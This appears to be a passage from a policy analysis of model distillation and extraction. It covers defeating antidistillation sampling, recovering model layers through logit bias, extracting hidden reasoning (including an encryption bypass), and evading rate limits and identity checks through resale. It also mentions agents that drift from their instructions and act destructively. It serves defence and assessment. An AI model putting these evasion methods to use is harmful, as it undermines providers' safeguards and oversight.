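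To test antidistillation sampling, the researchers kept the data budget at 5,231 school mathematics questions, the same set that Savani and colleagues used. The teacher had 7 billion parameters and the student 3 billion. They tried five strengths of the defence, all weak enough to keep the teacher's accuracy at 70% or higher, and varied the query budget from 5,231 queries to four times that number.

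With one query per question, basic clean-up of the answers on the attacker's own computer restored a good part of the student's accuracy. In the original tests, training on the answers had lowered the student's accuracy at the stronger settings, but after the clean-up it raised accuracy at every strength. Using some of the same 5,231 queries to repeat questions that the teacher had got wrong made little further difference.

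A larger query budget did much more to restore the student's accuracy. At the defence's three mildest strengths, about 10,500 queries, twice the number of questions, restored it almost completely. A laboratory with thousands of accounts can easily double its query budget, so a provider should not count on this defence to make up for weak limits.

The researchers also tested prefilling the start of the teacher's answer. Prefilling a single word raised the student's accuracy by about five percentage points. With the larger query budgets, this brought accuracy almost back to normal at all five strengths. Providers that have removed prefilling, perhaps for unrelated reasons, have therefore closed one way round the defence.

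The experiment was small, and its use of school mathematics questions helped the attacker. These questions have known answers, so the attacker can tell which ones to ask again. A laboratory that collects long coding sessions or essays would often find that harder. Libon and colleagues also tested only one defence, without the summaries of reasoning that the largest providers now use, and didn't vary the number of questions. But they weren't looking for the strongest attack. They cite concurrent work by Allouah and colleagues in which the student gave more weight to the answers it could learn most from. There too, such defences did much worse than against a passive student.

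### The cost to honest users

Antidistillation sampling makes answers worse for everyone, so honest users need more queries. If the teacher is right 70% of the time and every question is equally hard, a user who keeps asking until the answer is right needs about 1.4 attempts per question, or roughly 7,500 queries for 5,231 questions. Libon and colleagues argue that a fair test should allow the attacker at least as many queries as an honest user would need, which they call the matched-utility budget. At the stronger settings, that budget let the attacker recover nearly all of the student's accuracy. The defence would therefore work against a tight query limit, because the provider would have to raise the limit to make up for worse answers.

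The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American AI companies to subtly alter their answers only when they suspect distillation. According to SecureWorld, the alterations could include shallower reasoning, a different but still correct line of reasoning, or changes of style. The provider wouldn't tell the account holder, since a lab that knew could switch to another account or company, but the agencies want providers to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators. The agencies say the accused companies already check answer quality to detect such countermeasures, so the secrecy may not last long.

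Most honest customers would notice nothing under this approach, but those wrongly suspected could be badly affected. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 of a provider's 100,000 accounts are distilling. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 900 distillers and 990 honest customers, so more than half of the accounts with altered answers would belong to honest customers. Unlike people whose accounts are closed, these customers wouldn't know that they had anything to appeal. They may blame the model for slightly worse answers, or rely on a wrong conclusion that the unaltered model would have got right. SecureWorld adds that heavy users may now wonder whether this is happening to them, because the agencies have published the advice.

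Changing the line of reasoning but keeping the answer correct does an honest customer little harm. It may also do little harm to a student model, since most such changes had weak effects in Jiang's tests. Making the reasoning shallower is likely to hurt both the customer and the student model.

Outside assessors are at particular risk of being wrongly suspected of distillation because they often send thousands of similar prompts in a short time. If a provider silently altered its answers to a test account, the assessor could underestimate what the model can do and how much a rival could gain by distilling it. Assessors should therefore ask the provider to confirm in writing whether it altered answers to their test accounts.

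## What can be recovered from the answers themselves

A rival that distils a model needs many answers because each one teaches the student only a little. Attacks that aim to recover the model's parameters or hidden reasoning depend more on what the answers contain. A few hundred answers can reveal a whole model if they include the right numbers, but even millions may reveal almost nothing without them. A provider can therefore often defend better against these attacks by changing what its API returns than by accepting fewer requests.

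### Solving for a simple model

The simplest case comes from *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, the 2016 work on models hosted by Amazon and BigML. A logistic model estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

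probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

A model with *d* inputs has *d* + 1 unknown numbers, one weight for each input and a constant. The log-odds of the probability equal the weighted sum of the inputs plus the constant, so each exact score gives one linear equation in the unknowns. Scores for *d* + 1 different inputs are almost always enough to solve for all of them. If a lender's model used 20 facts about each applicant, someone could recover it completely from 21 exact scores. Any rate limit low enough to prevent that would make the service useless to customers.

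The researchers tested this on models they had trained in their own accounts to stand in for a victim's. Each copy matched the original on every test input.

| Service | Type of model | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic, handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic, census data | 1,485 | 2.5 minutes |
| BigML | Decision tree, credit records | 1,150 | 10.5 minutes |
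| BigML | Decision tree, survey answers | 4,013 | 35 minutes |

A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of questions, so it can't be copied by solving equations, but BigML's confidence scores helped to show which branch an input had followed. At $5 per 1,000 queries, the top of BigML's price range, the most expensive of these copies would have cost about $20.

When the services returned only a label, the attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries, and the copies matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs. An increase is expected, because a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information. Suppose an attacker wants each of the lender's 21 numbers to a precision of 20 bits, or about six decimal digits. That is 420 bits, so the attacker needs at least 420 labels, compared with 21 exact scores. In practice the attacker would need more, because many labels are predictable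 and give little information.

### One layer of a language model

Two papers from March 2024 showed that token probabilities can reveal part of the model that produced them. A language model's final layer turns a list of a few thousand numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary, so the scores can vary in only a few thousand independent ways. An attacker who collects enough complete sets of scores can work out the length of that list, known as the model's width, and most of what the final layer contains.

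Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tested this on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). OpenAI confirmed that all five widths they recovered were correct.

| OpenAI model | Width | Queries to find the width | Cost of the width | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | Under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
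| babbage-002 | 1,536 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | Under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | Under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers recovered the final layer of only the first two models and then deleted the data. To keep the other three models' weights secure, they only estimated what recovering that layer would cost. OpenAI asked them not to publish the widths of the gpt-3.5-turbo models, which were still in use.

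Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently and did publish an estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo. For under $1,000, they measured a width of 4,600 to 4,650. They thought the true figure was probably 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and errors in the data would push the estimate up. Open models of that width tend to have about 7 billion parameters, so the researchers guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo used about that many for each token. Its total could have been much higher, since some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

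The attacks left nearly all of each model unrecovered. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, for example, the final layer has about 131 million parameters (a width of 4,096 times a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens), roughly 2% of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover earlier layers, because the calculations in those layers aren't linear. They recovered even the final layer only up to a transformation that can't be determined from the scores. They found no immediate practical use for the recovered layer, and Finlayson and colleagues likewise thought that knowing the width would not help a competitor improve its own model.

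A rough calculation suggests that an attacker would need at least 480 million answers to recover the rest of a model's weights from text alone, about three times as many as Anthropic attributes to Alibaba's whole distillation campaign. This assumes that the model has a trillion parameters stored in 4 bits each, or 4 trillion bits in total, and that they can't be compressed. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 16.6 bits, so a 500-token answer carries at most about 8,300. The real number of answers would be far higher because text is mostly predictable, and nobody has published a way to recover the weights of a model this large from its text.

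### How the APIs changed

The 2024 attacks relied on two features that OpenAI and Google offered at the time. Their APIs returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and they let customers raise or lower the scores of particular tokens, for example to block unwanted words or keep answers in a fixed format. The second feature is called logit bias. After hearing from Carlini and colleagues, both companies changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

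Hiding the probabilities gave only limited protection. The best attack needed one query for every four token scores it recovered when the five highest probabilities were visible, and 3.7 queries per score, about 15 times as many, when it had only text. Finlayson and colleagues, using different methods, estimated that hiding the probabilities would raise the price of mapping a model like gpt-3.5-turbo from about $410 to about $16,400. A laboratory could easily pay that. They thought OpenAI was relying on this inefficiency for protection.

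Removing logit bias was the stronger measure, since Carlini and colleagues knew of no attack that worked without it, but it was also more annoying for customers who used the setting. As a compromise, they suggested letting customers forbid certain tokens but not adjust the scores of others. A provider could also let customers use logit bias or see probabilities, but not both in the same request.

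"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" also considers capping how often a customer could use logit bias with any one prompt, but finds several drawbacks. The cap couldn't depend on the model's width, or it would reveal the width. The provider would have to track every customer's past requests. To stop an attacker from spreading the work over many accounts, it would also have to pool those records across customers, which raises privacy problems. Replacing the logit bias setting avoids these drawbacks.

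General rate limits would still have been a bigger obstacle to this attack than the price. The queries were so short that 40 million of them cost only a few hundred dollars. But at 1,000 queries a day per account, sending them would take more than a century with one account, or 40 days with 1,000 accounts.

Outsiders can use the same measurements to check whether a company has quietly updated its model, or which model a service is really running. Finlayson and colleagues judged that these benefits outweighed the harm, and didn't think providers needed to change anything.

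But probabilities can also reveal things other than parameters. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the scores of a model's 20 most likely tokens were enough to predict, better than chance, details the model had taken in but had not been asked about. The effect appeared with as few as 100 examples. An assessor should therefore ask a provider which numbers its API returns, and in what combinations, before asking how many requests it allows.

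### What hidden reasoning is worth

Recent concern about extraction has focused mostly on protected reasoning, the working that providers hide. It is valuable to a rival mainly as training data, since it can contain information withheld from the final answer, as OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* points out.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls distillation from reasoning one of the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation. Anthropic says Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning late in its campaign.

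Customers can usually see a summary of the reasoning, so hiding the full version protects a provider only if a student model learns less from the summary. Two companies have tested this on their own models. Anthropic reported its experiment in October 2026, alongside *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). A student trained on full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. That 8.6-point gap is large for two well-trained models, but a rival with only the summaries would still have a capable coding model.

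*OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes an experiment on cyber skills that OpenAI published in November. A teacher model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra worked on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of the same student model, one on summaries of the teacher's reasoning and the other on the full text. Both students then went through a light round of reinforcement learning.

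OpenAI tested the students on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browser components, and on SEC-bench Pro, another cybersecurity test. It also compared two reasoning budgets, which let a student use about 520,000 or about 16,000 tokens, by a weighted count, to think about a task.

| Test | Stage and reasoning budget | Summaries | Full reasoning |
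|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning, large budget | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After, large budget | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After, small budget | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning, large budget | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After, large budget | 30.6% | 38.4% |

With the large token budget, training on full reasoning worked better than training on summaries in every comparison. With the small budget, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, possibly because full reasoning teaches a student to think at length, which can make it run out of tokens before it finishes. A serious attacker would probably allow a lot of thinking on a difficult task, so the large-budget results seem more relevant to the threat. But an assessor shouldn't quote one score as the value of hidden reasoning, because the result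 can depend on the budget.

OpenAI concluded that large amounts of full reasoning can give a student model skills beyond the original tasks, even if all of those tasks were permitted. This is similar to Anthropic's finding about dangerous abilities in distilled models. OpenAI says it is still testing other student models and training methods.

### What a student can learn from summaries

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), who work outside the companies, reached a more sceptical result. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, they point out that earlier tests of distillation defences measured the student right after it had trained on the teacher's answers. A rival laboratory would be unlikely to stop training there. In the paper's experiments on mathematics problems, reinforcement learning alone almost always worked better than distillation alone, and distillation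 followed by reinforcement learning worked best.

They explain this by comparing how often a student is right on its first attempt with how often it is right at least once in many attempts. Distillation mainly improves the second figure. The student becomes able to solve more problems, but unreliably, and reinforcement learning then makes the correct answers more frequent. Measuring only first attempts after distillation can therefore miss much of what the student has gained.

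OpenAI's figures show how misleading such a test could be. Before reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 1.5% on SEC-bench Pro, so hiding the reasoning would have looked like almost complete protection. After a light round of further training, the student scored 30.6%.

Javaheri and colleagues also retested antidistillation sampling, which makes a teacher's answers harder to learn from. They tested three strengths, which cut the teacher's own accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% in relative terms. After reinforcement learning, students trained on answers from the two milder settings had almost caught up with a student trained on unaltered answers. The harm to the student lasted only at the strongest setting, where the teacher was too inaccurate to be worth copying or paying for.

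In their most worrying result for providers, the researchers trained students on approximate reasoning reconstructed from summaries and final answers. After reinforcement learning, these students improved about as much as students trained on full reasoning. The reconstruction only had to be about as useful for training as the hidden original, not match it. The researchers made this comparison on open models, where they had the full reasoning, and also tested summaries from three closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about the results, and all three approved publication.

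At first sight this contradicts OpenAI, whose students still differed by 8 to 10 points after reinforcement learning. But there are several differences between the experiments:

- **Size and subject.** Javaheri and colleagues could afford reinforcement learning only for students of up to 3 billion parameters, and tested them on mathematics problems with short, checkable answers. Long cyber tasks may depend more on details that a summary leaves out.
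- **Amount of further training.** OpenAI's reinforcement learning was light. A longer round might have narrowed the gap, although on ExploitBench the gap grew from 6.4 to 9.8 points.
- **Use of the summaries.** OpenAI's student trained on summaries, not on reasoning reconstructed from them, so the experiment may understate what a more determined rival could gain.

Hiding a model's reasoning probably reduces what a rival learns, at least on long and difficult tasks, but the companies' experiments may overstate how well it works against a skilled laboratory. Users can still see a summary of the reasoning, so a provider should test what a student model can learn from that summary, under the same assumptions it would use to test any other defence. Javaheri and colleagues think any defence that leaves enough information to reconstruct the reasoning is likely to fail.

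### Screening requests and tying reasoning to its conversation

Even if summaries teach a student model a good deal, a provider still has reason to keep the full reasoning from leaking. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes safeguards for individual requests and others for coordinated campaigns. The safeguards for individual requests work in three places, according to 日本時事新聞.

As a first safeguard, OpenAI trains the model on examples of past successful attacks so that it refuses attempts to extract its reasoning but still answers ordinary requests for an explanation. The two are hard to tell apart, because a student who asks how the model reached an answer wants something similar. One classifier also screens requests before they reach the model, and another checks its output.

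The output check has to cover the text a model sends to outside tools as well as the visible answer. When a model works as an agent, it calls tools such as a search engine or a company's database, and the text it passes to them also reaches the customer's program. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, notes that OpenAI now scans this text before returning it.

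The encrypted reasoning that customers' programs send back on the next turn needs a different kind of protection. The customer can't read it, but the model has to, so strong encryption doesn't help if someone can get the model to repeat what it reads. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that attackers exploited this in a July 2026 campaign against OpenAI by moving reasoning from one conversation to another. OpenAI has fixed the flaw and says other companies' models have it too.

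With GPT-6.2, OpenAI ties each piece of reasoning to the messages before it. If any of those messages changes, the API discards the reasoning that followed. The API also stops older models with weaker protection from reading a newer model's reasoning. Otherwise, that reasoning would be only as well protected as the least protected model that could read the encrypted copy.

Other parts of an API can undo this work. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security company Xint found a flaw in the OpenAI feature that shortens long conversations. The flaw had let researchers move reasoning between models. OpenAI now advises other developers to check both answers and tool calls for leaks, keep a record of successful attacks, and rerun those attacks whenever they update a safeguard.

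### How far extraction has fallen

Both companies report large improvements, but they measured different things. Anthropic estimates from early evidence that its new methods have cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract by a factor of 10 to 100, or 90% to 99%, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

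An estimate from real traffic reflects what attackers actually do, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. If some distillers find a method that its detectors miss, the count falls even though the extraction continues. The count could also fall because distillers have moved to another company's model, or because Anthropic has closed their accounts. The estimate covers Anthropic's own platform, as 日本時事新聞 notes, but many customers reach Claude through other companies' clouds.

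Even a 99% reduction may leave enough to train on. Suppose, with invented figures, that a campaign used to collect a billion tokens of reasoning, or 100,000 examples of 10,000 tokens each. After a cut of 90% to 99%, it would still get 1,000 to 10,000 examples, at least as many as Muennighoff and colleagues selected for their main experiment. Such a cut would hurt larger campaigns more because they want broad coverage of coding and agentic work.

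In internal tests, OpenAI measured how often simulated attacks succeeded. Six different models played the attacker, adapting their approach to the target's responses with only the information an outside customer would see. 日本時事新聞 gives the average success rates for two kinds of attack.

| What the attack tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
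| Reasoning about an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning about the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The first rate fell by a factor of 270 and the second by about 25. An attacker who can choose between them will use whichever works better, so the fairest comparison is between the highest rate before, 54.0%, and the highest rate now, 0.9%. This 60-fold reduction is still very good.

Collecting 59,000 pieces of reasoning, the size of the pool that Muennighoff and colleagues used, would have taken about 109,000 attempts at the old rate. At 0.9%, it would take about 6.6 million, nearly all of them failures that a safeguard might flag. These figures assume that each attempt is a single query and that the success rate stays the same. An attack that takes several messages would require more queries. If the attacker finds one reliable method and repeats it, the number could fall sharply.

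Such a method may not show up in the averages. If an attack always worked but the six models tried it only once in 500 attempts, the average success rate would be 0.2%, assuming the other attempts failed. Like a universal jailbreak, the attack would be hard to find but easy to reuse. An assessor should therefore ask for the highest success rate of any single method as well as the average.

The two columns also differ in both model and safeguards, so they don't show how much each change contributed to the improvement. OpenAI has begun to apply some of the new protections to GPT-6 Astra, and testing that model before and after the update would better isolate their effect. These tests don't cover distillation from ordinary answers and summaries, which a rival can collect without attacking the model.

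### What honest developers pay

The new protections cause the most trouble for developers whose programs edit a conversation as it goes on. Programs usually send the whole history with each request, which makes long conversations cost more, so many replace old messages with summaries or shorten tool results. With OpenAI's newer models, either change makes the API discard the reasoning that followed. Changing some settings partway through has the same effect.

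Suppose an agent has completed 30 steps and used 2,000 reasoning tokens on each. If the program shortens a tool result from step 5, the model could lose its reasoning from the next 25 steps, or 50,000 tokens that the customer has already paid for. The model would then have to redo some of that reasoning. OpenAI warns that this can increase costs and delays and make the answers worse. It recommends that developers only add to the end of a conversation, without rewriting earlier parts. Developers who need to shorten a conversation can use OpenAI's own feature, which preserves the reasoning that follows.

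These demands are manageable for a new program, but an existing one may need substantial changes. They also make it harder to switch providers, since a program built around one company's rules for preserving reasoning may not suit another's. Anthropic has also had to ask some developers to change their programs, and it charges customers for requests that its safeguards block. It says they wrongly block under 0.1% of requests, while OpenAI's report gives no such figure.

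O'Shei objects to hiding reasoning at all. He argues that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to follow what an agent is doing. The reasoning isn't always reliable, but it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions. If the customer can't see it, the agent may run for longer before anyone notices, perhaps until it has done something destructive.

Summaries only partly address this objection. They may show that an agent is working on the wrong task, but they can leave out a short sign of trouble in a long piece of reasoning. A more detailed summary would help the customer but also give a distiller more to learn from. The provider can still monitor the full reasoning on its own servers, though it knows much less than the customer about what the agent was supposed to do.

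## The limits and identity checks that providers apply

Several earlier examples assumed a limit of 1,000 queries a day for each account, but real limits are far looser. A customer who has bought $5 of credit from OpenAI can send GPT-6 Astra up to 5,000 requests a minute, a rate that would reach 1,000 queries in 12 seconds.

The table shows the standard limits for paying customers. The figures come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's *Rate limits* as they stood in late November 2026, and from Google's Gemini API documentation as it stood in July. The per-minute figures are for GPT-6 Astra and the Claude Fable 5 models. Google shows its per-minute figures only to account holders.

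| Tier | How a customer qualifies | Monthly spending limit | Requests a minute | Tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Build | $5 of credit bought | $500 | 5,000 | 1 million |
| OpenAI Launch | $100 of credit bought | $5,000 | 10,000 | 4 million |
| OpenAI Grow | $500 of credit bought | $200,000 | 15,000 | 40 million |
| Anthropic Start | Usage history and account standing | $500 | 4,000 | 500,000 in, 100,000 out |
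| Anthropic Build | The same | $1,000 | 10,000 | 1.5 million in, 300,000 out |
| Anthropic Scale | The same | $200,000 | 13,000 | 4 million in, 800,000 out |
| Google Tier 1 | Active billing account | $250 | | |
| Google Tier 2 | $100 paid, and 3 days since first payment | $2,000 | | |
| Google Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, and 30 days since first payment | $20,000 to over $100,000 | | |

OpenAI moves customers to higher usage tiers automatically as they buy more credit. Google requires a waiting period as well as spending, and OpenAI did too until recently. In May 2026, OpenAI's tiers still required 7 to 30 days since the first payment, according to ScriptByAI. A waiting period makes closing an account more effective, because a replacement account has to start again at the lowest tier. Anthropic may put new organisations in an "Evaluation" tier below the ones in the table, and says these lower starting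 limits help it prevent fraud and abuse.

### What the limits were built for

All three companies mention abuse on the pages that explain their limits, but much of the explanation concerns capacity and billing. OpenAI gives the example of someone flooding the API to overload it, and also cites fair access and server load. Google says its spending limits protect customers from unexpected charges. Anthropic wants to prevent abuse with little effect on common usage patterns, and to share capacity fairly. None of these pages mentions jailbreak searches or distillation.

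A per-minute limit makes sense against overload, which can happen within minutes, but it does much less against an attacker who can wait. The next table shows how quickly one organisation on OpenAI's Grow tier could send the query volumes from earlier sections, assuming each query uses 1,000 tokens and costs one cent. Most of those queries went to other companies' models, so the table compares only the number of queries.

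| Volume | Queries | Cost | Shortest time under the request limit | Months under the spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search for a universal jailbreak, if three candidates in 1,000 work | 13,000 | $130 | 52 seconds | 1 |
| Pool behind the 1,000 selected examples | 59,000 | $590 | 4 minutes | 1 |
| AISI's search against a safeguard classifier | 660,000 | $6,600 | 44 minutes | 1 |
| Attributed to MiniMax in February | 13 million | $130,000 | 14 hours | 1 |
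| Attributed to Alibaba in September | 151 million | $1.5 million | 7 days | 8 |

A real search would take longer, because the attacker has to study failures before trying again. OpenAI also limits how fast traffic can grow. Its rule of thumb is that customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute should increase traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. That would extend the 44 minutes to about two hours.

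Only the largest campaign reaches the spending limit. OpenAI's lowest paid tier has a much tighter limit of 50,000 queries a month, but the credit an attacker buys to pay for queries also raises that limit, and $500 of credit qualifies them for the top tier.

Anthropic has more discretion over its tiers. At one cent a query, its Build tier allows 100,000 queries a month, so a search of 660,000 queries would take seven months. Moving to the Scale tier raises the spending limit 200-fold, which matters far more than the per-minute limits. Anthropic bases the move on usage history and account standing, and support staff can also raise limits on request. An assessor should ask how closely Anthropic checks customers when it raises their limits.

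Token limits can slow distillation when the answers are long. If each answer is 2,000 tokens, an organisation on the Scale tier can get 400 a minute from the Fable models, so collecting 13 million would take 23 days. At ten cents each, those answers would cost $1.3 million, which would take one organisation seven months to spend under its monthly limit. But the spending limit applies to each organisation, so seven organisations could together spend that much in a month.

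Anthropic reported in February that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had made 16 million exchanges, an average of fewer than 700 per account. If the limits then were similar to today's, a handful of accounts could have handled that volume. The laboratories more likely needed thousands because Anthropic does not sell access in China and kept closing accounts. This suggests that account closures and regional restrictions hindered them more than rate limits did.

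Per-minute limits also exclude requests that don't need an immediate response, which go into a separate batch queue. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, a top-tier customer can have up to 15 billion tokens in that queue at once. An assessor who counts only the per-minute limits will underestimate how much one account can send.

OpenAI's advice to its customers is closer to a security measure. It suggests that customers who offer automated or bulk access to others limit each user's total usage per day, week or month, with a hard cap or manual review for anyone who goes over. A longer period makes it less useful to wait for the limit to reset, and a review lets someone look at what the user was doing.

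### Proving who is behind an account

How well a per-account limit works depends on how easily an attacker can get another account. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Those bans cover every kind of violation, and people probably created many of the accounts in bulk, but new accounts evidently keep appearing after others are closed. Identity checks are meant to make replacement accounts harder to get.

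OpenAI introduced organisation verification in April 2025, as Singh reported in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask for business records, a government identity document or both before allowing access to certain models and features. It may check business details against official registration or tax records, and a person's portrait against a selfie. One person can verify only one account or organisation.

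In the earlier example, an attack drew 10,000 flags and used up 1,000 accounts. Under this rule, the attacker might need 1,000 people willing to show their identity documents, or 1,000 stolen or forged identities that pass the check. But customers who fail the check keep the access they already had, so the check protects only the models and features that require it.

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identity documents in April 2026. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says a request may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine integrity and safety checks. The user needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone who verifies an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities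 via Persona* reports that the company has not said what share of users it will ask.

Some accounts deserve more scrutiny because they come with special terms. In February, Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Anthropic offers start-ups $25,000 to $100,000 in credits, according to a July 2026 study by the identity-management company Okta. At one cent a query, $100,000 pays for 10 million queries, so a fraudulent start-up could run a fairly large distillation campaign at Anthropic's expense.

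The tightest control is vetted access, in which the provider approves each customer for a sensitive capability. According to OpenAI's verification page, some models and programmes require a separate review even after a customer has proved their identity. Anthropic has extended Project Glasswing, its restricted programme for defensive cybersecurity, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. A provider with a few hundred customers can learn how each one normally uses the model and telephone them if that changes. An attacker who loses access can't regain it by opening another account, but they might break into an approved customer's systems or recruit an employee there.

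### What resale does to a per-account limit

A reseller can undo much of this protection by sending its customers' prompts through its own accounts with the provider. Those customers may never have shown anyone an identity document.

Okta describes a grey market, often illegal, in which sellers offer access to well-known models at 70% to 90% below the official subscription price. Some buyers want to save money or stay anonymous, and others live in China, where American companies don't offer their best models. Okta found more than half a dozen services advertised on underground forums and messaging platforms, and considers them a small part of the market. Two accidentally exposed their user counts, both below 1,000. Chinese-language services appear to be more numerous and much larger.

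The sellers can offer these prices partly because they don't pay full price themselves. One of the two services said it used free credits that cloud companies give new customers, and the other said it used start-up credits. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* reports on an investigation by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found that sellers also use stolen credentials. According to Qian, some sellers substitute a different model for the one advertised, or sell their customers' prompts and answers as training data. Buyers may therefore get worse answers and give away confidential work.

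Resale weakens usage limits by mixing many people's requests in one account and spreading one person's requests over many accounts. An investigator looking at one account may see only a few suspicious prompts among hundreds of ordinary ones. Anthropic found one proxy network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. If 10,000 flags were spread evenly over a network of that size, each account would average half a flag, and a rule that closes accounts after 10 flags would close none of them unless the provider could link the accounts.

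The July 2026 campaign against OpenAI's protected reasoning was spread almost as thinly across users. According to 日本時事新聞, more than 4,000 users sent a total of 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July, or fewer than four each on average.

Resale also makes attacks cheaper. At a tenth of the official price, the search of 660,000 queries would cost $660 instead of $6,600, and the seller would pay to replace closed accounts. That is only slightly more than the earlier lone user's $500 budget. The saving is less certain if the seller substitutes another model, because a jailbreak found on that model may not work on the intended one.

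Governments have started to mention resold access in their warnings. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop. It said attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. The agency thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new type of attack. It did not say how many attackers used open models and how many used resold access.

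Okta recommends that providers require passkeys at sign-up. A passkey is a login credential tied to a device, so requiring one makes accounts harder to create in bulk. Okta also recommends short-lived credentials in place of permanent API keys, which are easy to resell. It sells both kinds of control, so its claim that passkeys would make this business uneconomic needs independent evidence. Okta concedes that passkeys wouldn't stop a determined person from opening an account by hand.

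### Contracts, sanctions and Congress

Contracts can at least clarify which uses a provider may stop. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from using its models or their answers to train a substitute for them. The ban covers writing training tasks, grading another model's answers and selecting data, even when the customer does the work for someone else and never trains a model. The policies also forbid attempts to extract protected reasoning by bypassing safeguards.

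Customers can still distil a model with permission. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, notes that OpenAI and some other developers offer business customers tools for doing so. OpenAI's policies exempt anything that a customer's agreement with the company expressly allows.

Companies now need OpenAI's review and approval before giving others direct access to its models. An app that only uses a model for its own features doesn't need approval for that use, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access*. The rule should make enforcement simpler, because OpenAI can cut off an unapproved reseller without proving that the reseller's customers were distilling a model. It will do little to deter sellers who already use stolen credentials, but it may discourage legitimate companies from dealing with them.

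In an April 2026 memorandum known as NSTM-4, the White House accused Chinese entities of industrial-scale distillation through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Three security agencies described the same kind of campaign in their September advisory. The memorandum is not a statute, and providers still have to find and close the accounts themselves.

By July, officials were threatening Chinese companies with sanctions, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). Just Security argues that the government could act under existing laws, starting with milder measures and escalating. OpenAI supports legislation that would let the government identify and sanction foreign actors who extract American models' capabilities. It was still calling for such a law in late November, so Congress had apparently not passed one.

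Sanctions could affect a large laboratory that needs foreign customers, investors or chips, but would hardly deter an anonymous criminal group or a lone user looking for a jailbreak. Even to sanction a laboratory, the government would first have to show who was behind the accounts, which resale makes harder.

### Who bears the cost

Toner (2026) testified to the Senate in April that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. Much of the burden of stricter checks falls on people who would never have attempted an attack.

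The most obvious drawback of identity checks is the risk to privacy. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that Persona, the company that runs Anthropic's checks, collects templates of users' facial geometry, which count as biometric data. Anthropic says that Persona holds the documents and selfies, and that Anthropic consults them only when needed, for example to review an appeal, and doesn't train models on them. These precautions are reasonable, but people can't change their faces after a data breach as they can change a password. A developer in the forum thread *OpenAI Non-Announcement* worried about what would happen to the data from OpenAI's checks if the verification company went bankrupt or was hacked.

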